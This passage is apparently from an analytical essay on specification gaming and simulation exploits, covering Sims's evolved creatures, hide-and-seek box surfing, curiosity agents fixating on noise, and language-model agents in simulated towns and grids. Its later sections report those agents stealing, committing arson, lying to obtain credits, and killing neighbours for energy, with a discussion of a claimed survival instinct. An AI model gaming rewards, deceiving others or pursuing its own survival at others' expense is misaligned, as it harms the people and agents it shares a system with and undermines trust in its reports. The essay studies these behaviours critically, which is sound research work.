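| 20 | 0.31 s | 4% | 50 times |

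For an oscillation at 20 radians per second, shortening the step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the energy growth over one simulated second from a factor of 50 to about 1.5, but requires ten times as many steps. A remedy that takes less computation is to update the speed first and use the new speed to update the position. With the original step, the energy then varies by about 10 percent either way but doesn't keep growing.

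### Twitching swimmers

The computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims ran into this problem while evolving the virtual creatures he published in 1994. Their bodies were jointed blocks, with joints driven by a network of simulated neurons. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims describes selecting them for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube.

The simulator at first used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements. But Lehman and colleagues report that some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The method's errors added up and drove the swimmers through the water at unrealistic speeds.

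The spring formula helps explain why the creatures twitched and why the twitching parts were small. A part that vibrates ten times as fast as a slow flipper gains a hundred times as large a fraction of its energy in each step. Small parts are light, so a given muscle can shake them faster. In the system Sims eventually published, the strength of the muscle at a joint depended on the larger of the two parts it connected, which would have let a big body shake a tiny part especially hard.

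We can't use the formula to calculate how much speed the swimmers gained, because they weren't weights on springs, water resistance took energy out of their movements, and Lehman and colleagues don't give the time step or the speed of the twitching.

Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the step when needed. After he fixed this fault and others, creatures evolved many ways of moving that were consistent with the laws of physics. Twitching therefore looks like a clear environment exploit.

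Sims also got a surprising result when he scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Real towers also pick up speed as they fall, so more accurate physics would not have prevented this. Sims had to change the test, letting each creature settle before he measured its movement.

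### Collisions

Simulated collisions can also create energy. If an engine checks for collisions only at the end of each step of length $h$, an object moving at speed $u$ may already have sunk as far as $uh$ into the ground. Engines commonly push the object out as if it had compressed a stiff spring, but it lost no energy to the spring on the way in. If the object would bounce on that spring at frequency $\omega$, the push can add up to $\omega^2h^2$ times its kinetic energy, the same fraction that the Euler method adds in one step. At 100 radians per second, a step of 0.001 seconds adds at most 1 percent, and a step of 0.01 seconds can double the energy.

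Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved many-celled soft robots for locomotion in a simulator that had an error of this kind. As a rule of thumb, the simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, which were assumed to be less stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, so their time steps were long. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them out, which made the robots vibrate rapidly across the floor.

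A robot in this world could inherit different physics from its neighbour, because its genes set its size and its size set the time step. Something similar happened in Tierra, where the organism 72etq got extra processor time by requesting more memory than it needed. In both cases the designer used size as a proxy for something else, and the organisms could easily change their size.

Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, changed how the time step was calculated and raised the minimum size of a robot. The first two changes corrected the physics. The third only banned the bodies that had exploited the faulty physics, so it would not count as a repair test by itself. Lehman and colleagues don't say which of the three changes mattered most.

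Sims's simulator had a collision fault too. Creatures bred for jumping evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. In NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots, players put up walls to teach the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's commercial engine and carried them up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went round the walls.

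Commercial physics engines also make these errors. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial engine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve, and errors accumulated until their body parts flew off in random directions. Under the Euler method, a spring oscillating at 20 radians per second would double its energy at every step of that length. Their engine used a more sophisticated method, but it still failed when movements were fast enough.

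Taylor and Massey dealt with this by counting the engine's warnings and stopping the simulation of any creature that caused too many. They also looked for impossibly high speeds. They scored creatures by distance moved, so a creature that flew apart might otherwise have scored very well. They thought evolution would almost inevitably find such weaknesses, and that any engine available at the time would need similar checks.

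### Surfing on boxes

The best-documented exploits of a physics engine by learning agents come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents in a simulated environment with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point for each time step in which no seeker could see any of them, and lost a point otherwise. Seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare.

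After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. Seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the playground. After 380 million games, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had expected the locking of the ramps to be the last stage.

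The agents could move a box while standing on it because their movement command applied a force to their own bodies whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that held on to the box took it along. A person standing on a cart can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push the cart back just as hard.

Making the agent push back on whatever it stood on would be a simple way to end box surfing, but it is less certain that the physics contained a mistake. Dharna and colleagues call the surfing a bug in the simulator and say the designers wanted strategies that didn't exploit flaws in the physics. But Baker and colleagues left that part of the physics unchanged and presented surfing as one of six stages of strategy. Hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

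The hiders found a less ambiguous fault. They could force a ramp through the wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner of the playground at the right angle. Solid walls are supposed to stop ramps, so this is an exploit even if the designers never wrote that intention down. The technology site Packt Hub also lists a trick by the seekers, who launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle.

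OpenAI commented that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Surfing appeared more than three times as late in training as ramp locking, so a team that had stopped at the expected last stage would have missed it.

### Overflow and impossible carbon

Some errors make a dangerous event look harmless. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

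The fault was in the calculation of the force on the hook. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so a program could get a perfect score by braking with enormous force.

William Punch had a similar experience when physicists asked him to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. He used their formula for the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the formula did not rule out. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They had tested the formula well for ordinary arrangements of carbon, but both results fell outside that range.

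### Learned physics

Programmers no longer have to write the physics themselves. They can train a neural network to predict what happens next in a game or a video, then let agents practise inside its predictions. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room.

Researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next moment of the game and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this model. In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

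The controller could read all of the network's internal state, which gave it far more information about its world than a human player has. It tended to find situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were poor.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned world more random by raising a setting called temperature. The table gives average survival, in time steps, of controllers evolved at each temperature, first in the learned world and then in the real game. A game lasted at most 2,100 steps:

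| Temperature | Learned world | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two calmest simulated worlds had learned nothing useful. Running the same controller in the real game tests how it would do if the simulation's errors were corrected, because the real game has the rules the researchers meant to copy.

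However, the first row doesn't measure the fireball trick, because at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller could get a perfect score without exploiting anything or learning to dodge. A more random world made exploits harder to find, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

The Doom agents' environment comes closer than most to having no reward function. The game gave no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber counted the time steps survived "to mimic natural selection". But survival time was still an ordinary fitness function, because the algorithm compared the controllers' survival times and used the best controllers to produce the next ones, rather than letting controllers reproduce by surviving.

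The same problem now affects robots. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot controllers inside a network that generates video of the results of the robot's actions. The network may show a successful grasp where a real robot would miss, and training then rewards the miss. Each generated frame feeds into the next, so errors grow in longer sequences. They also grow as the controller improves, because its actions become less like those in the recordings used to train the network.

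Jiang and colleagues started many of the imagined sequences near critical moments, so errors had less time to build up. They also retrained the network on recordings of the improved controller. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method that relied more on its learned world model reached 50.9 percent and made no progress on the longest tasks.

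Other robotics researchers report the same failure. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes comparison runs in which controllers partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to sequences in which the model's predictions are badly wrong. These systems all train on a reward, but they show that better simulators haven't eliminated the problem.

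### Circuits in the real world

One way to avoid simulation errors is to evolve designs in the real world, where the physics is always right. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* did this with a reconfigurable chip, which lets software rearrange its connections. The circuits had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and each circuit's score was based on its measured performance on the chip.

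After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit depended on the temperature in the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, performance fell. Those components seem to have influenced the circuit through a subtle electromagnetic effect.

According to Dharna and colleagues' account of *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm. Their score rewarded the right frequency, a steady rhythm, and any measurable output, even noise.

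One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds for which the researchers sampled each output, only 50 cycles at the target frequency.

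The laws of electromagnetism can't contain implementation errors, because nobody implemented them. But the designer chooses the surroundings and can be wrong about what they contain. Bird and Layzell wanted the circuit to make its own signal, and they could have enforced this with a metal enclosure that blocked radio waves. The radio would presumably have failed inside one. Its success also depended on a loose score, and a longer sample might have exposed it without shielding.

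Thompson's circuit is harder to call an exploit. Its dependence on one chip and one temperature would be a serious fault in a product, but the circuit did its intended task, and Thompson wanted evolution to explore designs that engineers would not consider.

### What would carry over to a world without a score

Most of the cases so far are old, dating from 1994 to 2019, and today's physics engines are more stable than the ones Sims or Taylor and Massey used. Every case also had a score, so none shows that organisms would exploit faulty physics where nothing rewards speed, height or a steady signal.

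Even without a reward function, there is good reason to expect creatures to exploit a physics engine's errors, because moving with less energy leaves more for reproduction. Suppose creatures in a simulated pond have to swim to find food and use energy to move their muscles. If they gain 6 units of energy from food per metre and use 5, they have 1 left to store for reproduction. A creature that gets most of its motion from the engine's errors might use only 1 unit per metre and store 5, so it would have enough energy to reproduce after a fifth of the distance.

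Whether creatures benefit from exploiting physics errors depends on how the simulation deducts energy for movement. PolyWorld deducted energy according to how strongly an agent performed an action, whatever the result. Under a rule like that, creatures use none of their own energy for the extra motion that errors in the physics engine produce. If the program instead deducted energy for every gain in kinetic energy, including gains from errors, twitching to exploit those errors could use as much energy as ordinary swimming.

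Some physics faults would be less useful to creatures without a score. Being thrown into the air helps a creature only if there is food to reach or a predator to escape, and PolyWorld's cannibals prospered while hardly moving. An overflow that records a violent collision as harmless might be more useful, since it could save a creature's life. So might a fault that lets creatures push food through a wall to a place only one family can reach, which would resemble what the hiders did with the ramps.

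Exploitation of a physics fault might also take longer to spread without a reward function. Sims selected creatures for speed in every generation, so even a slight gain could count. In a pond with plenty of food, a swimmer that is 1 percent faster may leave no more offspring than its neighbours. Selection would then favour exploiting the fault only if a mutation produced a larger benefit or food became scarce.

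### Evidence from worlds without a score

The closest direct evidence comes from Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*. They turned standard robotics tasks and Atari games into tests of survival. Each organism was a small neural network that played its own copy of the game and occupied one cell in a row. At each time step, it had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. Nothing ranked the organisms, but those that survived longer had more chances to reproduce.

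In one version of Pong, an organism died if the ball got past its paddle and gained nothing by winning points. The organisms evolved to find a position where the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same spot, so they could leave the paddle still and the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ended the game and killed the organism, so organisms shot every alien but one and kept dodging it. In a boxing game where a single punch was fatal, they stood in a corner and jabbed, and the opponent kept walking into their fists and backing away.

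These are good examples of organisms exploiting an environment that has no reward function, but the games' physics worked normally, and the organisms were exploiting predictable opponents and rules about when a game ends. Schmidgall and Hays describe the Pong stalemate as a weakness in the environment's design. An opponent that played somewhat randomly would probably have ended it.

When Schmidgall and Hays required organisms to win points in Pong at regular intervals, the stalemate disappeared. The organisms found another fixed position, from which they never lost a point and occasionally won one. It relied on the ball bouncing off the side of the paddle instead of the front. This is closer to a quirk of physics, but nothing in the paper suggests that the game's programmers meant the sides to behave differently.

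In one robotics case, a two-jointed arm lay on a flat surface. It gained energy when its tip touched a target, which then moved elsewhere, and it died when its energy ran out. Schmidgall and Hays expected the arm to reach carefully for the target. Instead, it evolved to spin rapidly while folding and unfolding, so that it swept across every place the target could be. After they made movement use energy, the arm returned to slow, precise reaching.

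That change successfully repaired an energy rule, much like Yaeger's energy requirement for births. It isn't evidence of faulty mechanics, because the simulator seems to have calculated the motion correctly. A real arm could spin in the same way if its motor had unlimited power. It is unclear whether the researchers overlooked the energy used by movement or first left it out for simplicity and reconsidered after seeing the result.

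The arm's world wasn't entirely free of a task either, because the experimenters had chosen to give it energy for touching the target, much as Avida gives processor time to programs that solve chosen problems. The same is true of two simulated robots, one shaped like a cheetah and the other a two-legged walker, that gained energy by moving forwards. The first version of Pong comes closer to having no task, since it had only a condition for death.

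Schmidgall and Hays report no exploits by the cheetah or the walker. They found the walking solutions rather obvious and thought the tasks left little room for alternatives. This is weak evidence that the physics had no exploitable errors, because they present the first solution they obtained for each task and describe the movements only briefly. A gait that gained a little energy from a simulation error at each footfall could easily pass for a good gait.

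In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) describe a world they built of simple organisms with neural controllers and no fitness function. They question whether an artificial world's departures from our own are errors. If organisms will only ever live in the artificial world, they argue, "there is simply a difference" between the two worlds, and it does no harm.

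An artificial world doesn't have to copy ours, but the Euler method fails to follow even the laws the programmer wrote. For example, it changes the energy of a frictionless spring, which should stay constant under those laws.

There is still no clear published case of organisms exploiting an error in simulated mechanics in a world where they are born and die but are not scored. Thomas Miconi's Evosphere and Lee Spector's simulated worlds are natural places to look for one. For now, the claim that unscored organisms will exploit faulty mechanics is an inference from scored systems and from the exploitation of other kinds of rules.

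Limited computing power may partly explain the gap. Sims could simulate one creature at a time, but an ecology needs many creatures in the same world. Taylor and Massey note that Jeffrey Ventrella, who studied the evolution of large populations, used simpler bodies and a simplified physical environment, which had only two dimensions in later models. Simpler physics has fewer faults for organisms to exploit. Exploits may also go unnoticed when there are no suspiciously good scores, like Feldt's, to reveal them.

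Computers are now fast enough to test this directly. An experimenter could put the same population of swimmers, which feed and reproduce without any score, in two simulated ponds that differ only in whether the engine updates motion with the Euler method or an accurate one. If twitching spread only in the Euler pond, in repeated runs, it would be the missing example of a population exploiting a physics error without a reward function.

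## Learning agents with no task reward

A simulated animal can inherit a useful habit without learning during its life, but a reinforcement-learning agent changes its behaviour as it goes and needs a signal to determine which changes to keep. If a designer removes the task reward without replacing it, the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore substitute another signal, most often a reward for curiosity or novelty. These rewards are still objectives, and an agent may satisfy them in ways the designer didn't want.

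### Curiosity and random noise

The original curiosity reward, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, pays an agent for being surprised. The agent carries a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

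Here $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes after acting at time $t$, and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is what its model predicted. If the observation is a picture, the formula sums the squared errors of all the pixels. The model keeps learning, so familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward. The agent then has to go somewhere new to get more.

This fails when something in the world can't be predicted. Suppose a television shows static, with each pixel equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so each pixel pays 0.25 however long the agent watches. A screen of 100 pixels pays 25 per look. Compare that with a new room whose reward starts at 40 and halves with each visit:

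| Visit | New room | Television |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 |

Once an agent with no task reward has visited a room, it gets more intrinsic reward from watching a television, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that finds a television in a maze and stands still in front of it.

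Watching the television is ordinary specification gaming, because the designer rewarded surprise but wanted exploration. It isn't an environment exploit, since the television is meant to show static and no rule of the environment needs fixing.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) was the largest early test of curiosity by itself, and its results were fairly encouraging. Agents trained on many games without the games' rewards. One got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario, and a simulated robot learned something like juggling. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides of Pong, they learned to keep rallies going.

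Burda and colleagues attribute part of this success to how the games were designed. Designers arrange levels to lead players onwards, so a player who seeks out new things usually makes progress, though not in some Atari games. Curiosity was therefore a proxy for progress, much as points were a proxy for racing in CoastRunners.

The same researchers put a noisy television in a maze that did have a reward. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the reward consistently. They also point out that this can happen without true randomness, because a weak model or information hidden from the agent can make an orderly world just as unpredictable.

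One remedy is to have the model use mainly features that reveal which action the agent took, so it can filter out static that the agent doesn't affect. This failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control that changed the picture unpredictably with each press, because the noise was then a consequence of the agent's own actions.

Another remedy, also from 1991, rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making wrong ones. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so in principle it gets no reward for watching the television.

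In practice, the agent has to estimate its improvement, and noise can distort the estimate. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, sees a 1, and moves its prediction to 0.55. Measured on that same 1, its squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. This looks like progress, but the next value is still just as unpredictable. In tests reported in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), raw prediction error failed completely as a reward when parts of the world were random. Schmidhuber's early measure of improvement also gave reward on the random parts, and could do worse than wandering aimlessly.

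After thirty-five years, researchers are still trying to keep curious agents from fixating on noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) called robust exploration around such noise an open problem and proposed a new way to measure learning progress. *CIG* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as fetching keys while giving them a noisy display that they can refresh at any time.

### Why the Pokémon agent stopped to watch flowers

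The agent that got stuck in the first town of Pokémon Red had a reward for novelty, which is closely related to curiosity. Whidden's program kept a collection of shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was within a set distance, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

As Whidden told Dharna and colleagues, this seemed to work at first because it helped the agent leave its starting room quickly. But outside, the moving water, flowers and characters could combine in a huge number of ways. For example, ten items that move independently, with four positions each, have more than a million combinations. Not every combination would differ enough to earn a reward, but enough of them would to keep an agent in town.

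Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, so the animations no longer earned repeated rewards and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The fix probably worked because moving flowers change only a small part of the picture, while a new area changes most of it. A higher threshold wouldn't help with static that filled the screen.

Dharna and colleagues say the trap depended on random animation, a reward for novelty, and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that registered only that flowers were present would not have fallen into it. But they warn that such an agent might find other ways to produce novelty in the features it did register.

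The flowers were supposed to move, and Whidden fixed the reward without changing the game, so this wasn't an environment exploit either. It's good evidence that removing a task reward doesn't prevent reward gaming, but it's weak evidence about a world in which nothing rewards the agent.

### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Novelty search rewards new behaviour rather than new observations. The researcher has to describe each behaviour with a few numbers so that the program can check whether a similar one has already occurred.

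Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted to find many ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. According to Dharna and colleagues, Batra's team described each gait by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. A foot that never left the ground scored 1. A score near 0 for both feet seemed impossible, since the humanoid would have to travel without using its feet.

Simulations like this usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because the robot isn't judged on a long spell of thrashing on the floor. Batra's team removed the limit to see what their algorithm would find. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

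Lehman and colleagues' older collection includes a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved quickly without touching its feet to the ground. There is reason to expect such results from a search for variety. If researchers divide each foot's contact time into ten bands, two feet give 100 combinations. The combination that everybody believes impossible will stay empty while the others fill up, so anything that reaches it counts as new, whether the robot gets there with an odd gait or through an error in the physics.

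Nothing suggests that the humanoid exploited an error in the simulated physics. A real robot might also be able to slide on its hips, and the team had deliberately removed the height limit. They discovered that the limit, whose official purpose was to save time, had also been helping to specify that the robot should walk on its feet.

It's also doubtful that this system lacked a task score. Dharna and colleagues say the algorithm rewarded new behaviour instead of success at walking, but they also discuss it alongside quality-diversity algorithms, which look for behaviours that are both different and good. A reward for moving forwards may have remained. The case is better evidence about hidden assumptions than about what happens without a task.

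### Rewards that parents revise

Curiosity and novelty rewards are fixed formulas. A designer could instead let rewards change over the generations, so that agents come to pursue whatever helps them survive. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried this in a simulated ecosystem whose animals, called Ents, eat plants, mate and die. While alive, they learn to maximise a reward:

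$$R = \theta_f\,\text{food} + \theta_b\,\text{offspring} + \theta_c\,\text{coins} + \text{other terms} - \text{pain}$$

Each $\theta$ is a coefficient that sets how much an Ent values something. Bailey started with 0.3 for food, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin picked up. The other terms cover three more goods that Ents can exchange. Bailey deliberately made coins useless, and collecting them took time that an Ent could have spent eating or mating.

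Under Bailey's algorithm, RULE, each Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with an expectation of how much reward each item should have brought by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares her record with this expectation. Her offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient for coins if they have brought her more reward than expected, and a lower one if they have brought less. Only the penalty for pain never changes.

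This comparison doesn't favour sensible rewards by itself. A mother who wasted her life collecting coins passes on a stronger preference for them. But Ents that collect many coins leave fewer offspring on average, so most revisions come from mothers who collected few. In the Price equation, the revisions count as transmission, and the differences in mothers' numbers of offspring count as selection. All Ents share a single learned policy, so their coefficients act rather like votes on how the whole population should behave.

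Bailey first found that a steady supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds always wiped out a population that had stopped learning. The main experiment started at 10 coins and raised the supply well past 50, at either of two speeds. These are the numbers of populations that survived:

| | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
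| RULE and genetic evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The first row combines four versions, with and without learning and genetic evolution. Learning delayed extinction but never prevented it, because the Ents kept learning to pursue the same reward. With RULE, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations. The zero in the last row shows that two ways of adapting don't necessarily work well together. Under that kind of pressure, the Ents' genes shifted towards smaller bodies and shorter lives.

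In another experiment, Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins", which gave Ents energy and raised their chance of reproducing. Strong vitamins gave 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn started with. All 12 populations survived, and their coefficient for coins rose to the maximum of 1. The coefficient for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones.

Bailey intended the vitamins to work this way. If a programmer had given coins that much energy by mistake, much as Yaeger let PolyWorld's parents create well-fed children without losing any energy, RULE would have responded identically, and the Ents would have come to value coins more than food. Correcting the code would not immediately remove this preference. In the vitamin runs, the coefficient took between 4,000 and 8,000 simulated seconds to reach its maximum, or 20 to 40 full Ent lifetimes, and unlearning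 the preference might take as long.

RULE therefore moves the problem from the reward to the world. Births and deaths select among the rewards, so a flaw in the rules for birth and death can end up in what the agents pursue. The rewards also still depend on the designer, since Bailey chose which things could be rewarding, their starting values and the penalty for pain. The method can also fail when the signal is clear. When coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died before they could learn to leave them alone.

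### Rewards written by language models

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve reward functions. Each reward is a short program, paired with a policy trained to maximise it. One language model, the Planner, decides which rewards to use as parents and what to change. Another, the Mutator, writes the new programs. The agents never train on the environments' own task rewards.

Something still has to decide which rewards survive. In each generation, the system scores every policy under every reward. A reward stays in the population only if the policy trained on it scores higher than all the others and also beats random behaviour. Here are some invented scores for a one-legged robot:

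| Policy | Height reward | Speed reward | Balance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for height | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Trained for speed | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Trained for balance | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rewards for height and speed are kept, but the reward for balance is dropped because the policy trained for speed balances better than the one trained for balance.

Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card game without a goal and on three physics simulations. The final populations showed 1.8 times as much behavioral diversity as those from a version without the Planner. In the card game, they also set ten tasks in advance and trained a controller to choose among the evolved policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller did better overall than policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes.

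These results are useful for building a varied set of skills, but the survival rule doesn't protect against gaming. It keeps rewards that an agent can learn to satisfy and that produce a specialist. If the best way to earn the height reward were to trigger a collision error like the one in Sims's simulator, that reward would survive as easily as one that produced real jumping. It might even do better, since policies trained for other purposes would be less likely to find the error. This comparison also determines all births and deaths in Habitats, so the system is still a contest judged by criteria its designers wrote.

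### Crime in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the original report on language models left to run a virtual town, doesn't give the impression that agents with no assigned goal discovered crime for themselves. Readers could get that impression from Live Science's September 2026 story, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*.

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI set up five towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The towns had the same places, roles, laws and starting resources, and differed only in the language models behind the agents. Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their achievements for a vote, receive as gifts, or steal.

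The crimes in this table are punches, thefts and arson. The totals are those that IFLScience quotes from the team, except for the Claude town's zero, which is in the report itself:

| Model | Survivors | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 352 |

The report's exact numbers may be unreliable. It gives a total of 352 crimes for the mixed town, but its breakdown adds up to 237. It also lists 28 cases of arson by an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern held, but they report results from only one run of each.

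These crimes used tools that the designers had included to create moral dilemmas. There were separate tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings, and each did what its description said. The crimes therefore didn't exploit a mistake in the world's rules, so there is nothing for a repair test to fix.

The agents also had goals. Their instructions warned "YOU WILL DIE" if energy ran out, and gave them an ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment." They had to maintain an Influence score too, which, according to the instructions, they could raise by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions" such as punching, although violence was a crime.

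The instructions for individual roles went further. Those for Anchor, the "conflict mediator", included the statement "Complacency is the enemy" and recommended physical confrontations. In the Grok town, Anchor shouted "punch the complacency out!" while hitting a neighbour on the first day. Live Science reports that the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but in this town the fighting started within hours.

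Claude's agents received the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions alone can't explain the agents' behaviour. The threat of death wasn't enough to produce sensible behaviour either, since GPT-5-mini's agents broke few laws but failed to keep themselves alive. The differences between the towns must come largely from the models, whose training had already given them different habits. Akkil and colleagues didn't run a town without the goals and role descriptions, so we can't tell how much those contributed.

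The town does contain something closer to gaming. Agents could raise their Influence by writing blog posts, and the designers expected some to publish low-effort posts for that purpose, so they added another language model to reject such posts. Claude's law-abiding agents also begged for credits by claiming to have none, and the town's records showed that 18 of these claims were false. A lie sent to five neighbours counted five times, so the habit was less common than that number suggests. All the messages flagged as deceptive in the Claude town, including some from declared experiments, came from about six episodes.

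### Killing for energy on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a much simpler world and told the agents much less. The world was based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. Each piece of food provided 50. Agents could share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

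The prompt described these rules without telling agents to survive or reproduce. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced anyway, and their population grew exponentially.

One experiment placed two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy, and provided no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

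Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on as before. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, which the game framing weakened. A simpler reading is that GPT-4o was continuing a different kind of story in each version. The energy rules were the same in both, so they alone can't account for the change.

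Even that change is uncertain. The percentages imply only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. They interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task, but turning back may also have been a reasonable response to an impossible task. The models that always went ahead got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure.

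Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. The prompt may have encouraged it too. At every step, it listed reproduction among the possible actions and showed each agent its energy, its descendants and its age in "steps survived". A reader familiar with games could easily take these figures for a score.

Killing a neighbour for its energy was also a listed action that worked as described. Agents would be exploiting the world's rules if, for instance, a coding mistake let them keep the energy they gave away, so that two of them could live indefinitely by passing it back and forth. Neither Masumori and Ikegami nor Akkil and colleagues describe anything like that.

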